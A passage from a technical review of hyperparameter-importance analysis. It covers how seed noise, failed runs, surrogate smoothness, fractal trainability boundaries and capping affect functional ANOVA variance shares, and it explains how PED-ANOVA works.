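If the noise is normal and has the same variance everywhere, the estimate from m pairs has a relative standard error of √(2/m), which is 32% with 20 pairs and 20% with 50. The repeated configurations should be a random sample of the search space. Lourie and colleagues model the noise near the best configuration as having constant variance, but repeats made only there give little information about the noise elsewhere.

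Fixing the seed hides the variation between seeds but does not remove its effect on the scores. Koster and Sigrist trained with one fixed seed and treated the score as deterministic. Repeated runs would then give identical scores, so the estimated noise would be zero. But the seed would still raise or lower each score by an amount that depends on the configuration, and the decomposition would attribute those differences to the hyperparameters.

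Benchmarks that replace training with a surrogate have a similar weakness. *BOHB* (2018), which introduced a hyperparameter optimizer, acknowledges that two real evaluations of one configuration can differ, while its surrogate benchmarks always return the same value. A configuration may therefore look best because of a small fluctuation in the scores used to fit the surrogate. The neural-network experiments on sampling bias also used deterministic surrogates, so their evaluations included no new variation from random seeds.

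Noise can also make an optimizer's sampling more uneven. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) describes a search over reward settings for a system that steers aircraft away from each other. For many settings, three models trained in the same way behaved differently. The optimizer responded to this variation by exploring further, and it kept choosing configurations in the noisy regions. The researchers overrode some of its choices by hand, so the logged runs depended on the optimizer, the noise and the researchers' judgement.

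### Crashed and diverged runs

Some runs produce no usable score because the loss grows without limit or the network doesn't fit in memory. The analyst can drop these runs, cap their loss or give them a penalty value. This choice can change each hyperparameter's share of the variance as much as the choice of surrogate can.

In the six-loss example, training might fail only in the run with a small batch and the high learning rate. If the analyst drops that run, a tree that splits only on the learning rate fits the other five losses exactly and predicts a loss of 4 for the failed run's settings.

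| Treatment of the failed run | Learning rate | Batch size | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop it (the tree predicts 4) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cap it at 5, the worst successful loss | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Record a loss of 10 | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| Record a loss of 100 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Dropping the failed run removes the evidence that batch size matters. With a penalty of 100, nearly all the variance comes from the difference between successful and failed runs, and raising the penalty further hardly changes each hyperparameter's share of that variance. The shares then reflect which hyperparameters make training fail, and differences among successful runs barely affect them.

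Failed runs can be common enough that the loss assigned to them matters. In the architecture search in *Quantifying the effect of representations on task complexity* (2019), about 35% of the networks did not complete training, often because they had too many pooling layers or ran out of memory. The researchers reported a large artificial loss to the optimizer for each failure and left the effect of this practice to future research. At that failure rate, if the successful losses had a variance of 1 and the penalty were 10 above their mean, the difference between success and failure would account for 97% of the total variance.

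A penalty can also damage the surrogate. *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (2024) points out that a fixed penalty creates a large jump in the function at the boundary of the crash region, which a Gaussian process models badly. In an example from *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* (2022), such a jump led to a short fitted length-scale, which made predictions worse everywhere, even far from the crashes. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that keeping the function smooth at this boundary may take substantial expert knowledge.

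The 2022 benchmark uses a softer penalty. It fits a Gaussian process to the successful runs, makes a pessimistic prediction for each crashed configuration, limits that prediction to the range of successful scores, and adds it to the data. This suits an optimizer, which only needs to avoid the crash region, but is less suitable for importance analysis because the added scores come from the surrogate the analyst is trying to check.

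Dropping a failed run is reasonable when the failure had nothing to do with the configuration. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) simulated machine crashes while tuning the learning rate and weight decay of an image classifier, and recorded each crash as an accuracy of −2. The crashes did not depend on the hyperparameters, and the schedule allowed about five in 140 steps. If the other accuracies were all about 0.9, five such values would produce a variance of 0.29, which is more than is possible for real accuracies between 0 and 1. The methods that in effect ignored the crashed runs explored the configurations better.

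When the configuration causes the failures, two analyses are clearer than one. The first scores every run as 0 for success or 1 for failure and calculates the variance shares for that score. The second uses only the losses of successful runs. Successful configurations rarely fill a box-shaped region of the search space, so the hyperparameters are no longer independent in the second analysis and the ordinary variance shares need not add up to 1. PED-ANOVA does not need a penalty value for failed runs because it uses only the order of the scores. Watanabe and colleagues note that it can handle infinite and missing results without preprocessing.

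## How smoothness assumptions shape the result

Every surrogate predicts scores for untested configurations, so it needs an assumption about how performance changes between the tested ones. A Gaussian process assumes that performance changes gradually, at a rate set by the length-scales, while a tree assumes that it stays constant within box-shaped regions of the search space. The assumption hardly matters when there are plenty of runs spread over the search space, but it can determine much of the result when there are only 50 or 100 runs and ten hyperparameters.

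### From prediction error to share error

A surrogate's average prediction error limits how wrong its variance shares can be. Let f be the true average performance, g the surrogate, and e the root-mean-square error, so that e² is the average of (f − g)² over the search space. The limit takes three steps:

1. Functional ANOVA uses only averages and subtractions, so the part of f − g that belongs to a set U of hyperparameters is f_U − g_U.
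2. The variances of all the parts of f − g add up to at most e². The average of (f_U − g_U)² is therefore at most e² for any single U.
3. The root-mean-square size of a sum is never more than the sum of the root-mean-square sizes. The sizes of f_U and g_U therefore differ by at most the size of f_U − g_U.

Since the root-mean-square size of a part is the square root of its variance, this gives

|√V_U(f) − √V_U(g)| ≤ e

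Suppose a surrogate's mean squared error is 10% of the true variance, which most people would call good, and one of the surrogate's components has a variance of 18% of the true variance. The square roots of 0.18 and 0.10 are 0.424 and 0.316, so the square root of the true component's share of the variance lies between their difference, 0.108, and their sum, 0.740. The true component could therefore account for anywhere from about 1% to 55% of the true variance.

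A variance share also divides by the total, which the surrogate can get wrong too. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, proves that the true share S and the surrogate's share Ŝ still satisfy

|S − Ŝ| ≤ e/√V

where V is the true total variance. This holds for main effects, interactions and total shares, with any type of surrogate and any choice of runs. In the example no share can be off by more than 32 percentage points. To guarantee every share to within 5 points, the surrogate would have to explain 99.75% of the variance.

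Panin also gives a sharper version, which multiplies the right-hand side by √(S(1 − Ŝ)) + √(Ŝ(1 − S)). If the surrogate's share in the example is 18%, this version puts the true share between 1% and 47%. The sharper version is most useful for small shares. If a hyperparameter has no effect, the surrogate's total share for it can't exceed e²/V, which is 10% in the example, so a total share of 12% would show that the hyperparameter has some effect.

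These are worst cases. To reach the 55%, the surrogate would have to shrink one component to 57% of its true height and get everything else exactly right. Six hyperparameters have 63 main effects and interactions, and if the error were spread evenly over them, the component worth 18% would truly be worth between 15% and 22%. But Panin proves that the sharper bound can't be improved in general, because some functions reach it for any S and Ŝ strictly between 0 and 1, so a good average error doesn't guarantee a good estimate of a particular share.

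### Measuring the error over the whole space

The bound depends on the surrogate's error over the whole search space, with the same weighting as the decomposition. Panin estimates this error from test configurations drawn at random from that weighting and not used to fit the surrogate. His formula assumes noise-free scores. If each score comes from a single training run, the mean squared difference between prediction and score also includes the seed noise, which the analyst has to subtract. For example, if the mean squared difference is 0.15 and repeated runs give a noise variance of 0.05, then e² is about 0.10.

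Panin extends the bound to runs that come from another distribution, such as an optimizer's, by multiplying the error on held-out runs by a factor that depends on how sparse the runs are in the least-sampled region. In the earlier example, where 180 of 200 runs were in the best tenth of the space, the other 90% has a ninth of the runs it would have under uniform sampling. The factor is the square root of nine, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on held-out runs allows an error of up to 0.3 over the whole space. If the optimizer never enters some region, the factor is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the error.

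The smoother the true function, the fewer runs it takes to reduce the error. For noisy scores, one of Panin's bounds on the expected squared error of a share shrinks like n^(−2p/(2p + d)), where n is the number of runs, d the number of hyperparameters and p roughly the number of derivatives the function has. With six hyperparameters, halving this bound takes 16 times as many runs when p is 1 and 2.8 times as many when p is 6, but nobody knows p for a real training process. These rates apply to surrogates built from polynomials or waves, with enough terms for the number of runs.

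### What a kernel assumes before any runs

A Gaussian process implies a distribution over variance shares before it is fitted to any scores. *On ANOVA decompositions of kernels and Gaussian random field paths* (2014) shows that the kernel itself has a functional ANOVA decomposition, which determines the distribution of the main effects and interactions.

For a product kernel the expected variances follow from one number per hyperparameter. Let the kernel be a product of factors kᵢ, each equal to 1 when the two values are the same, and let aᵢ be the average of kᵢ over two independent random values of hyperparameter i. Along that hyperparameter, a random function with this factor has a variance of 1 at every point. Its average over the range has a variance of aᵢ, which leaves 1 − aᵢ for the variation around the average. Because the factors multiply, the expected variance of the part for a set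 U is

E[V_U] = Π (1 − aᵢ) over i in U, times Π aⱼ over j not in U

With a squared exponential kernel, aᵢ is 0.8 when the length-scale is 0.56 of the hyperparameter's range. If every hyperparameter has this value, the expected variance is divided like this:

| Hyperparameters | Main effects | Pairs | Triples | Higher orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 89% | 11% | – | – |
| 6 | 53% | 33% | 11% | 2% |
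| 10 | 30% | 34% | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | 6% | 14% | 21% | 60% |

With ten hyperparameters, main effects account for only 30% of the expected variance, even though no one chose the model to favor interactions. This share also depends strongly on the length-scale, rising to 68% when the length-scale equals the full range (aᵢ = 0.92) and falling to 3% when it is 0.3 of the range.

The runs then move the shares away from these starting values. In the earlier example with four noisy runs, the two possible settings of each hyperparameter had a correlation of 0.5, so aᵢ was 0.75 and the interaction had 14% of the expected variance before the runs. The observed losses had an interaction share of 33%, and the posterior mean gave 25%, between the prior and observed shares. With fewer runs per hyperparameter, the estimated shares stay closer to the kernel's starting values. Fitting the length-scales helps,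 but the same data then have to determine both the length-scales and the shares.

An additive kernel, the sum of one kernel per hyperparameter, rules out interactions. *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis* (2011) describes ANOVA kernels, which are products of factors 1 + kᵢ. Expanding the product gives a constant, every single kᵢ, every pair kᵢkⱼ and so on, which allows some control over the order of interactions. With ten hyperparameters and aᵢ = 0.8, main effects account for 59% of the expected variance under this kernel. If each kᵢ is multiplied by 0.1, they account for 92%.

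Fitting both a product kernel and an ANOVA kernel to the same small log shows how much the interaction share depends on the kernel. If the share is 40% with the product kernel but 10% with the ANOVA kernel, the log contains little information about interactions.

### A cliff in one corner

Training often works over most of the search space and fails in a corner. Suppose two hyperparameters each run from 0 to 1, and the loss is 1 when both exceed 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The corner covers 4% of the space, so the mean loss is 0.04 and the variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Each hyperparameter's marginal loss is 0.2 when that hyperparameter exceeds 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.0064. The true shares of the total variance are 1/6 for each main effect and 2/3 for the interaction.

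An additive surrogate can't represent the interaction, so even with unlimited data it assigns a share of 1/2 to each hyperparameter and 0 to the interaction. It predicts a loss of 0.36 in the corner, 0.16 where only one hyperparameter exceeds 0.8, and −0.04 everywhere else. Its mean squared error is two-thirds of the true variance. Its error in the interaction share is also two-thirds, the largest that Panin's sharper bound allows, so a simple function and a popular kind of surrogate can produce the worst case.

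Even a surrogate that allows interactions can't detect the effect unless at least one run lands in the corner. Fifty uniformly random runs all miss it with probability 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%. Every score is then 0, so the total variance is 0 and the variance shares are undefined. In practice, another hyperparameter's slight effect or noise from the seeds makes the scores vary a little, and this small variation accounts for 100% of the variance. Held-out runs may not reveal the problem, since 20 random test runs also have a 44% chance of missing the corner. It takes 74 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one run in the corner.

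Corners get smaller as more hyperparameters are involved. If training fails only when three settings all exceed 0.8, the corner is 0.8% of the space, and 50 runs have a 67% chance of missing it. In this example, the triple interaction accounts for 52% of the variance and each main effect for 3%.

The shares also depend on the corner's size, so a surrogate that finds the corner can still get them wrong. If it places both edges at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the shares become 23% for each main effect and 54% for the interaction. With both edges at 0.9, they are 9% for each main effect and 82% for the interaction. A tree can represent the corner with two splits if it avoids the problems with greedy splitting described earlier, but the positions of those splits depend on where the nearest runs lie.

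### One length-scale for the whole range

A typical Gaussian process uses one length-scale across the whole range of a hyperparameter, but a surface with a cliff needs at least two, because performance changes abruptly there and hardly at all on either side.

Suppose that four runs lie at equal steps along one hyperparameter and score 0, 0, 1 and 1. The cliff is somewhere between the second and third runs. Let the process have a squared exponential kernel, a prior mean of 0.5 and no noise. Halfway between the first two runs the true loss is 0, but the prediction depends on the length-scale:

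| Length-scale | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- |
| a quarter of a step | 0.36 |
| half a step | −0.07 |
| one step | −0.17 |

With the short length-scale, the runs provide little information about the points between them, so the surrogate's predictions there return most of the way to the prior mean. With the long one, the surrogate must bend sharply to pass through all four scores, and it overshoots on both sides of the cliff. A length-scale of half a step does much better here, but the predicted loss still climbs gradually between the second and third runs.

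Both errors affect the decomposition. The ramp spreads the cliff over a wider range, and the dips and bumps add variation in a region where performance is constant. When the cliff depends on two hyperparameters, the decomposition attributes some of this false variation to their interaction. More runs near the cliff would help, but an optimizer that minimizes loss does not choose runs for that purpose.

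### Evidence from complete grids

How much this matters depends on what real surfaces look like. Pushak and Hoos (2022), in *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, studied eight cases in which they or others had trained every configuration on a grid. Four were small feed-forward networks, each on a different data set, with 62,208 configurations and four training runs per configuration. The others included XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, which they ran just over two million times on a grid with 11 hyperparameters, using 14.7 years of processor time.

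They tested whether each surface could have a single valley. Using a confidence interval for each configuration's loss, they looked for a path from the best configuration to every other along which the loss could stay level or rise while remaining within the intervals. If any configuration had no such path, they rejected the hypothesis of a single valley. To make sure the test could detect multiple valleys, they also shuffled the losses among the configurations and checked that it rejected the shuffled surfaces.

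They first varied one numerical hyperparameter at a time, with the others at their best values. Of the 45 resulting curves, 44 were compatible with a single valley and 37 with a convex one, which curves upward everywhere. None of the full surfaces was convex, but all had a single valley or came very close. Their project page, *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes*, describes the exceptions as very small. A few hyperparameters interacted strongly, but most didn't, particularly near good configurations.

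The one curve that failed both tests was an artefact. For XGBoost's *subsample* setting, which controls how much of the data each tree uses, the middle of three values looked much worse than the other two. Four of the five runs at that value had exceeded a time limit of 960 seconds, and the experimenters had recorded an error rate of 1 for each. When they tried 21 values, the jump in error disappeared. A time limit can evidently create a jump in error unrelated to how well the model learns.

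This evidence is encouraging but doesn't show that the surfaces are smooth. At least ten of the 45 curves came from grids with only three values, and a three-point curve has a single valley as long as the middle value isn't the worst. The cliff in the corner would also count as a single valley, because its loss never falls on the way from the good region to the bad one. Pushak and Hoos also warn that functional ANOVA is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters when a small fraction of their values perform extremely badly.

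They computed functional ANOVA directly from the grids, without a surrogate, including interactions among up to all 11 hyperparameters. To show why high orders matter, they give the function |x − y|, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The interaction accounts for 80% of its variance, not all of it as they write. Averaging over y gives (1 + x²)/2, which varies with x, so each main effect accounts for 10%.

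### The ExaTune grids

Dick and Lonsway (2026), in *EXATUNE*, published eight more complete grids, with a total of 285,080 configurations. They present large-scale analysis of this kind as new, though Pushak and Hoos's XGBoost grid alone was larger and *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) had already addressed the subject. The ExaTune grids have finer steps for several hyperparameters, so they are more useful for judging smoothness.

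Dick and Lonsway measure smoothness with Moran's I and a ruggedness index. Both rely on neighbouring configurations, which differ by one step in one hyperparameter. Moran's I is roughly the correlation between the scores of neighbours, so it is near 1 on a smooth surface and near 0 on a random one. The ruggedness index is the average variance within a configuration's immediate neighbourhood, divided by the variance over the whole grid.

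| Model and data set | Configurations | Moran's I | Ruggedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, MNIST | 1,000 | 0.966 | 0.035 |
| Random forest, UCI Adult | 70,200 | 0.848 | 0.120 |
| XGBoost, Gestational Diabetes | 4,862 | 0.718 | 0.272 |
| XGBoost, Maternal Risk | 4,862 | 0.869 | 0.065 |
| XGBoost, Titanic | 112,320 | 0.728 | 0.223 |
| Nearest neighbours, Wine | 32,040 | 0.692 | 0.458 |
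| Ridge regression, Diabetes | 8,316 | 0.626 | 0.006 |
| Gradient boosting, California Housing | 51,480 | 0.825 | 0.087 |

A surrogate that predicted each score by copying that of a random neighbour on the grid would have a mean squared error of 2(1 − I) times the variance, ignoring edge effects. That is 7% of the variance for the support vector machine but 62% for nearest neighbours on Wine. A real surrogate would do better because it can average over many runs, but it rarely has a run one grid step away.

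A surface that is easy to model can still have a low value. If an unordered choice has a large main effect, neighbours that differ in that choice will differ a lot, yet any tree can represent the difference with one split. Dick and Lonsway use alphabetical order to decide which unordered choices are neighbours, so their figures depend partly on names. The two figures for ridge regression are also hard to reconcile, since neighbours that differ so little should correlate more strongly than 0.63.

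Dick and Lonsway also ran four optimizers with 100 trials each on seven of the grids. The optimizers tried between 0.09% and 2.1% of the configurations, and their best scores were on average only 0.001 to 0.002 below the true optimum. Dick and Lonsway conclude that such searches miss cliffs, secondary optima and interactions. But low coverage alone doesn't show that a surrogate fitted to those trials would get the shares wrong, and they didn't fit one. Because the complete grids are available, fitting a surrogate and comparing its shares with those from the full grids would now take fairly little computation.

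Variance shares can reveal little about the optimum. In the XGBoost grid for Gestational Diabetes, fewer than 0.1% of the configurations score in the top 5% of the score range, so a surrogate could flatten that peak completely and still give nearly correct variance shares.

A complete grid is practical only when there are at most about six hyperparameters and the model trains quickly. Dick and Lonsway say their approach suits classical models, not deep learning.

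### Fractal boundaries between success and failure

In neural networks, the boundary between hyperparameters that lead to successful training and those that don't can be very intricate. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 units at each point on a grid of two learning rates, one for each layer. He zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification and training a new grid of 4,096 × 4,096 networks each time. New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude. This happened in all six conditions he tried, including different activation functions, small random batches of data, and a grid that varied the initialization instead of one of the learning rates.

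*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) repeated the experiment with a small transformer of 95,973 parameters, trained to predict characters in Shakespeare. It used two learning rates, one for the attention layers and one for the rest of the model. A chaotic border surrounded a stable region, with similar patterns at every magnification.

Such fractal boundaries may be common, because even a simple loss function can produce them. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on a single number x with the loss x² + ε cos(2πx/λ), a bowl with ripples of height ε and width λ. The boundary between learning rates that converge and those that diverge became fractal once ε/λ² exceeded about 1/(2π²), or 0.05, which is also the point where the ripples make the loss non-convex. A small change in the learning rate slightly shifts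 where the next step lands, but the slope there may be quite different, so the difference grows from step to step.

No surrogate could reproduce a fractal border from a few hundred runs. But it may not have to, because functional ANOVA averages over areas, and a border can be endlessly detailed without covering much area. If a boundary in a plane has fractal dimension D, it takes about w^(−D) squares of width w to cover it, up to a constant. Each has an area of w², so together they cover about w^(2−D). With squares one hundredth as wide as the search space and a constant of 1, the area is:

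| Fractal dimension | Area covered |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary line) | 1% |
| 1.2 | 2.5% |
| 1.55 | 13% |
| 1.98 | 91% |

A surrogate with a smooth edge inside the squares can be accurate everywhere else. Suppose half of all configurations fail, the border region covers 1% of the space, and the surrogate predicts a loss halfway between success and failure throughout that region. If its predictions are correct everywhere else, its mean squared error is 1% of the variance. By Panin's bound, every variance share is then within 10 percentage points of its true value, and the error is probably much smaller.

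This argument gets weaker as the dimension approaches 2. Torkamandi measured dimensions between 1.54 and 1.98, so in some places the border fills most of the picture at any practical resolution. However, he measured them in magnified windows close to the border, and the effect on the shares depends on how much of the whole search space such windows make up. Part of the border's intricacy may also come from his definition of success, which requires, among other things, a loss below a fixed cut-off. Where many configurations finish near the cut-off, tiny differences in loss put them on opposite sides of it.

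Both experiments also used the same initial weights for every configuration, whereas functional ANOVA is meant to describe the average over seeds. Near the border, a configuration may converge with one initialization and diverge with another, so averaging would probably turn much of the fine pattern into a gradual rise in the failure rate. In a log with one run per configuration, the same pattern would look like seed noise.

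The border between stable and unstable training matters more to someone interested only in good configurations. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best hyperparameters are typically near this border. If the search space is narrowed to a small region around them, the border can cover a much larger share of it.

### A simpler surface near the optimum

Lourie and colleagues provide the best evidence that neural-network surfaces are smooth where performance is good. Besides the language model described at the start, they used 1,024 random configurations each for DeBERTaV3, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and ResNet18, an image classifier.

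Near an optimum with loss y*, a smooth loss surface is approximately quadratic, so the configurations with a loss below y fill an ellipsoid. Its volume grows like (y − y*)^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. The best scores in a random search should therefore follow a particular distribution, plus normal noise from the random seeds. Lourie and colleagues looked for the loss below which the observed scores fit this distribution, without mapping the surfaces.

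The fit was excellent, and the region was surprisingly large. It contained 44% of the configurations for the small language model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. It was smaller for two other image classifiers, at 18% for AlexNet and 20% for ConvNext Tiny. The cut-offs were chosen by eye. Other surfaces could in principle produce the same distribution of scores, but a quadratic surface is the most natural explanation because the results agree across several models.

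To examine the noise, they retrained eight ResNet18 configurations, from poor to excellent, 128 times each. The scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst configuration. Their standard deviation was larger for poor configurations, but as configurations improved it settled at about 0.0012 in error rate, well before the quadratic region began. A Gaussian process with constant noise is therefore reasonable for good configurations but wrong where training is unstable.

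A quadratic surface is also easy to decompose, because each of its terms contains at most two hyperparameters and so it has no interactions of three or more. A Gaussian process with long length-scales can fit it from few runs. Whether a surface looks quadratic depends partly on the scale of each hyperparameter. Lourie and colleagues recommend starting with a logarithmic scale for positive hyperparameters and a logit scale, which stretches the range near both limits, for those bounded on both sides. These scales should also help the surrogate, but changing a hyperparameter's scale changes how its values are weighted, and therefore the variance shares.

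But the quadratic region doesn't cover the whole search space. If losses are much higher outside it, that difference dominates the variance, as the penalties for crashed runs did earlier. The variance shares for the whole space then mostly show which hyperparameters take training out of the good region. Outside that region, the loss may also change abruptly.

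## Measuring importance among good configurations and in conditional search spaces

Most search spaces contain many configurations that nobody would use, and functional ANOVA gives each of them as much weight as the best one. A few terrible configurations can even affect the result more than thousands of reasonable ones. An engineer who wants to improve a working model then gets importance shares that mostly reflect how training goes wrong.

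### A few very high errors

In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein and Hutter (2019) trained neural networks for every configuration in the four grids that Pushak and Hoos later tested for single valleys. Each network had two hidden layers and nine hyperparameters. With results for the whole of each grid, they could calculate variance shares directly, without a surrogate. On a protein-structure data set, the initial learning rate had the largest share, but the shares of individual hyperparameters and pairs were all very small. Klein and Hutter attribute this to a few configurations with very high errors, which occurred only for a few combinations of several hyperparameter values.

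To see how strong this effect can be in a simplified case, suppose that one of the 62,208 configurations has a huge error and all the others have the same small one. A hyperparameter with D values then has a main-effect share of (D − 1)/62,207, which is 0.008% for the six learning rates. The nine main effects add up to 0.04%, and all the pairwise interactions add up to 0.43%. A single configuration causes all the variance, but more than 99% of it belongs to interactions of three or more hyperparameters.

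When Klein and Hutter repeated the analysis on only the best 10% and the best 1% of configurations, other hyperparameters became important too. They also changed one setting at a time in the best configuration for the protein data. Doubling the learning rate, the most important hyperparameter over the whole grid, raised the error by only 0.7%, while changing the first layer's activation function raised it by 40%.

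### Capping bad results

As a simple remedy, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2014 to replace every score worse than some threshold with the threshold itself before fitting the random forest. The threshold can be the score of the default configuration, or the score that only the best quarter of configurations reach. All bad configurations then have the same score, so the remaining variation comes from differences among good ones and from the gap between good and bad.

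They tried both thresholds on 16 combinations of a solver (a program for hard combinatorial problems) and a set of problems. These are three of them:

| Solver and problems | Shares | No cap | Cap at best quarter | Cap at default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPLEX, CLS | main effects | 55% | 2% | 5% |
| | pairs | 5% | 4% | 15% |
| CPLEX, RCW | main effects | 58% | 16% | 6% |
| | pairs | 6% | 33% | 15% |
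| SPEAR, SWV | main effects | 76% | 19% | 74% |
| | pairs | 8% | 21% | 11% |

With the cap at the best quarter, the total share of the main effects fell in 15 of the 16 cases, while the share of the pairwise interactions rose in 10. The largest relative drop in the main-effect share was for CPLEX-CLS. Hutter and colleagues explain that in such extreme cases, one or more hyperparameters caused most of the overall variance but were best left at their defaults, because changing them could make the solver much worse but never better.

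After capping, main effects and pairs together explain only 6% of the variance for CPLEX-CLS. The other 94% comes from interactions of three or more hyperparameters, or from noise that the individual trees fitted. The effect of capping also depends on the threshold. For SPEAR on the SWV problems, capping at the default changed the shares very little, probably because the default was slow enough that the cap affected few configurations.

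### Capped regions still count

Watanabe and colleagues object that the capped configurations stay in the average, so the result still depends on how much bad territory the search space contains. Suppose that only one learning rate works. With that learning rate the loss is 0 for low weight decay and 0.5 for high weight decay, and every other configuration has a loss capped at 1. The shares then depend on how many useless learning rates the experimenter included:

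| Configurations | Learning rate | Weight decay | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 learning rates, 1 useful | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 learning rates, 1 useful | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| Only those with a loss below 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Among the good configurations, only the weight decay is left to choose, but its main effect shrinks to 1% of the variance as the range of learning rates grows.

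The later fANOVA documentation describes cutoffs that exclude regions where the predicted score is outside a chosen range, instead of capping the scores there, so the average leaves out regions with bad scores.

In 2018, Biedenkapp and colleagues proposed another approach, which varies one hyperparameter at a time around the best configuration. Watanabe and colleagues show that this doesn't confine the analysis to good configurations either, because each hyperparameter still moves over its full range. In their example, two inputs that run from −5 to 5 affect the loss equally outside a small circle, but only the first matters much inside it. Varying each input around the optimum gives variances of 55.6 and 60.5, so the second input looks slightly more important.

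### How PED-ANOVA works

PED-ANOVA excludes bad configurations entirely. It also replaces the score with a yes-or-no question, which makes the calculation fast:

1. Sort the runs by score and choose two nested groups, such as the best 10% (the outer group) and the best 1% (the inner group). The outer group can also be all the runs. Watanabe and colleagues call the two fractions γ and γ′, and Optuna's code calls them *region_quantile* and *target_quantile*.
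2. For each hyperparameter, estimate how its values are distributed in each group. The method puts a small bump at every observed value and adds the bumps up, which gives a density p(u) for the outer group and p′(u) for the inner one.
3. Calculate the Pearson divergence D, which is the average of (p′(u)/p(u) − 1)² over the outer group. It is zero if the two densities are the same.
4. Multiply by (γ′/γ)² to get the variance v = (γ′/γ)² D. Divide each hyperparameter's v by the sum over all hyperparameters to get percentages.

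The result is a main-effect variance like those in earlier sections, but for a score that is 1 in the inner group and 0 in the rest of the outer group. This score averages γ′/γ over the outer group. Its marginal at u is the fraction of outer configurations with the value u that also belong to the inner group, which is (γ′/γ) p′(u)/p(u) by Bayes' rule. Subtracting the average from the marginal, squaring the difference and averaging over the outer group gives v.

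Suppose there are 1,000 runs, so the outer group has 100 and the inner group 10. Two optimizers are equally common in the outer group, but eight of the ten best runs use the first. The density ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so D is 0.36 and v is 0.0036. Of the outer runs with the first optimizer, 16% are in the inner group, compared with 4% of those with the second.

Watanabe and colleagues write that the exact percentage of the total variance isn't available when there are many hyperparameters. For the yes-or-no score, however, the total variance is (γ′/γ)(1 − γ′/γ), which is 0.09 here, so the optimizer's main effect is 4% of the total. If no other hyperparameter had a main effect, the rescaled figure would be 100%.

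The densities are one-dimensional, so PED-ANOVA misses pure interactions. If the best runs are those in which two settings match, each setting on its own can have the same distribution in both groups, and both get zero importance. Watanabe and colleagues also give a formula for interactions, but the printed version for pairs has a sign error. It subtracts 1 where it should add 1, so two hyperparameters with no effect would appear to interact.

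### Reversed rankings and speed

Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on the four-input function described earlier, in which the first input has the largest weight over most of the space and the smallest near the optimum. They drew 10,000 random configurations and first compared the best 10% with the whole space, which ranked the first input as most important. When they compared the best 1% with the best 10%, the second and third inputs ranked highest and the first mattered less.

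The second input had about 20% of the importance for reaching the best 10%, whereas functional ANOVA on a random forest gave it about 3%. The forest's figure is lower because the first input causes much larger differences far from the optimum, and computing the variance squares these differences.

They also analysed JAHS-Bench-201, a benchmark that predicts the accuracy of image classifiers from their hyperparameters. They queried it for all 41 million configurations on a grid with 12 hyperparameters. These are the results for three of the hyperparameters on the CIFAR10 images:

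| | Functional ANOVA, whole space | Best 10% against all | Best 1% against all | Best 1% against best 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation 3 (one layer's type) | 65% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Width of the network | 2% | 60% | 35% | 9% |
| TrivialAugment (random changes to the training images) | 0% | 4% | 13% | 28% |

The last three columns are from PED-ANOVA. Operation 3 dominates the variance over the whole space, but even among the best 1% its values are spread quite evenly. Width matters most for reaching the best 10%. After that it hardly needs tuning, because most of those networks already have the largest width. Random changes to the images matter most for the final step.

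On this data set, capped functional ANOVA and PED-ANOVA agreed on the top two hyperparameters, whether the threshold was the best 10% or the best 1%. They disagreed on Fashion-MNIST, where functional ANOVA capped at the best 10% gave width only 4% of the importance and PED-ANOVA gave it 41%. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that accuracy on Fashion-MNIST had levelled off by that threshold, leaving little variation for functional ANOVA to attribute to any hyperparameter.

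The choice of width can still matter despite its low figure in the last column. Watanabe and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a hyperparameter at its default only if its importance is low both for reaching the outer group and within it.

PED-ANOVA is also much faster than decomposing a forest. It took less than a second on 100,000 runs, while Optuna's functional ANOVA was estimated to take more than a week. It handled 100 million runs in under a minute. The method counts repeated values together and rounds continuous ones to a grid, so one part of its running time grows in proportion to the number of runs and the other with the square of the number of distinct values per hyperparameter.

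### What PED-ANOVA loses

The yes-or-no score ignores how much configurations differ within each group. Suppose the best 10% of configurations have an accuracy of at least 90%. One hyperparameter raises accuracy from 89.9% to 90.1%, and another raises it from 89% to 95%. If both move the same number of configurations over the threshold, PED-ANOVA rates them as equally important. The advantage is that the result stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the runs, so perplexity and cross-entropy give the same importances.

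Seed noise can also determine which configurations end up in the inner group. Good configurations often perform similarly, so this is a bigger problem for the best 1% than for the whole space.

PED-ANOVA fits no surrogate for the score, but its density estimates also assume smoothness. Suppose the inner group's values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the range, and the outer group is spread evenly. The true divergence is 4.6. With ten runs in the inner group and bump widths set by Scott's rule, a standard formula, the smoothing alone would reduce the divergence to about 3.8. Where good performance ends abruptly, the bumps also spread some density past the boundary.

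Without smoothing, chance differences would be a bigger problem. In the example with two optimizers, ten runs would rarely divide evenly among five equally common choices, so a hyperparameter with five such choices and no effect would have an expected divergence of about 0.36, as large as the optimizer's.

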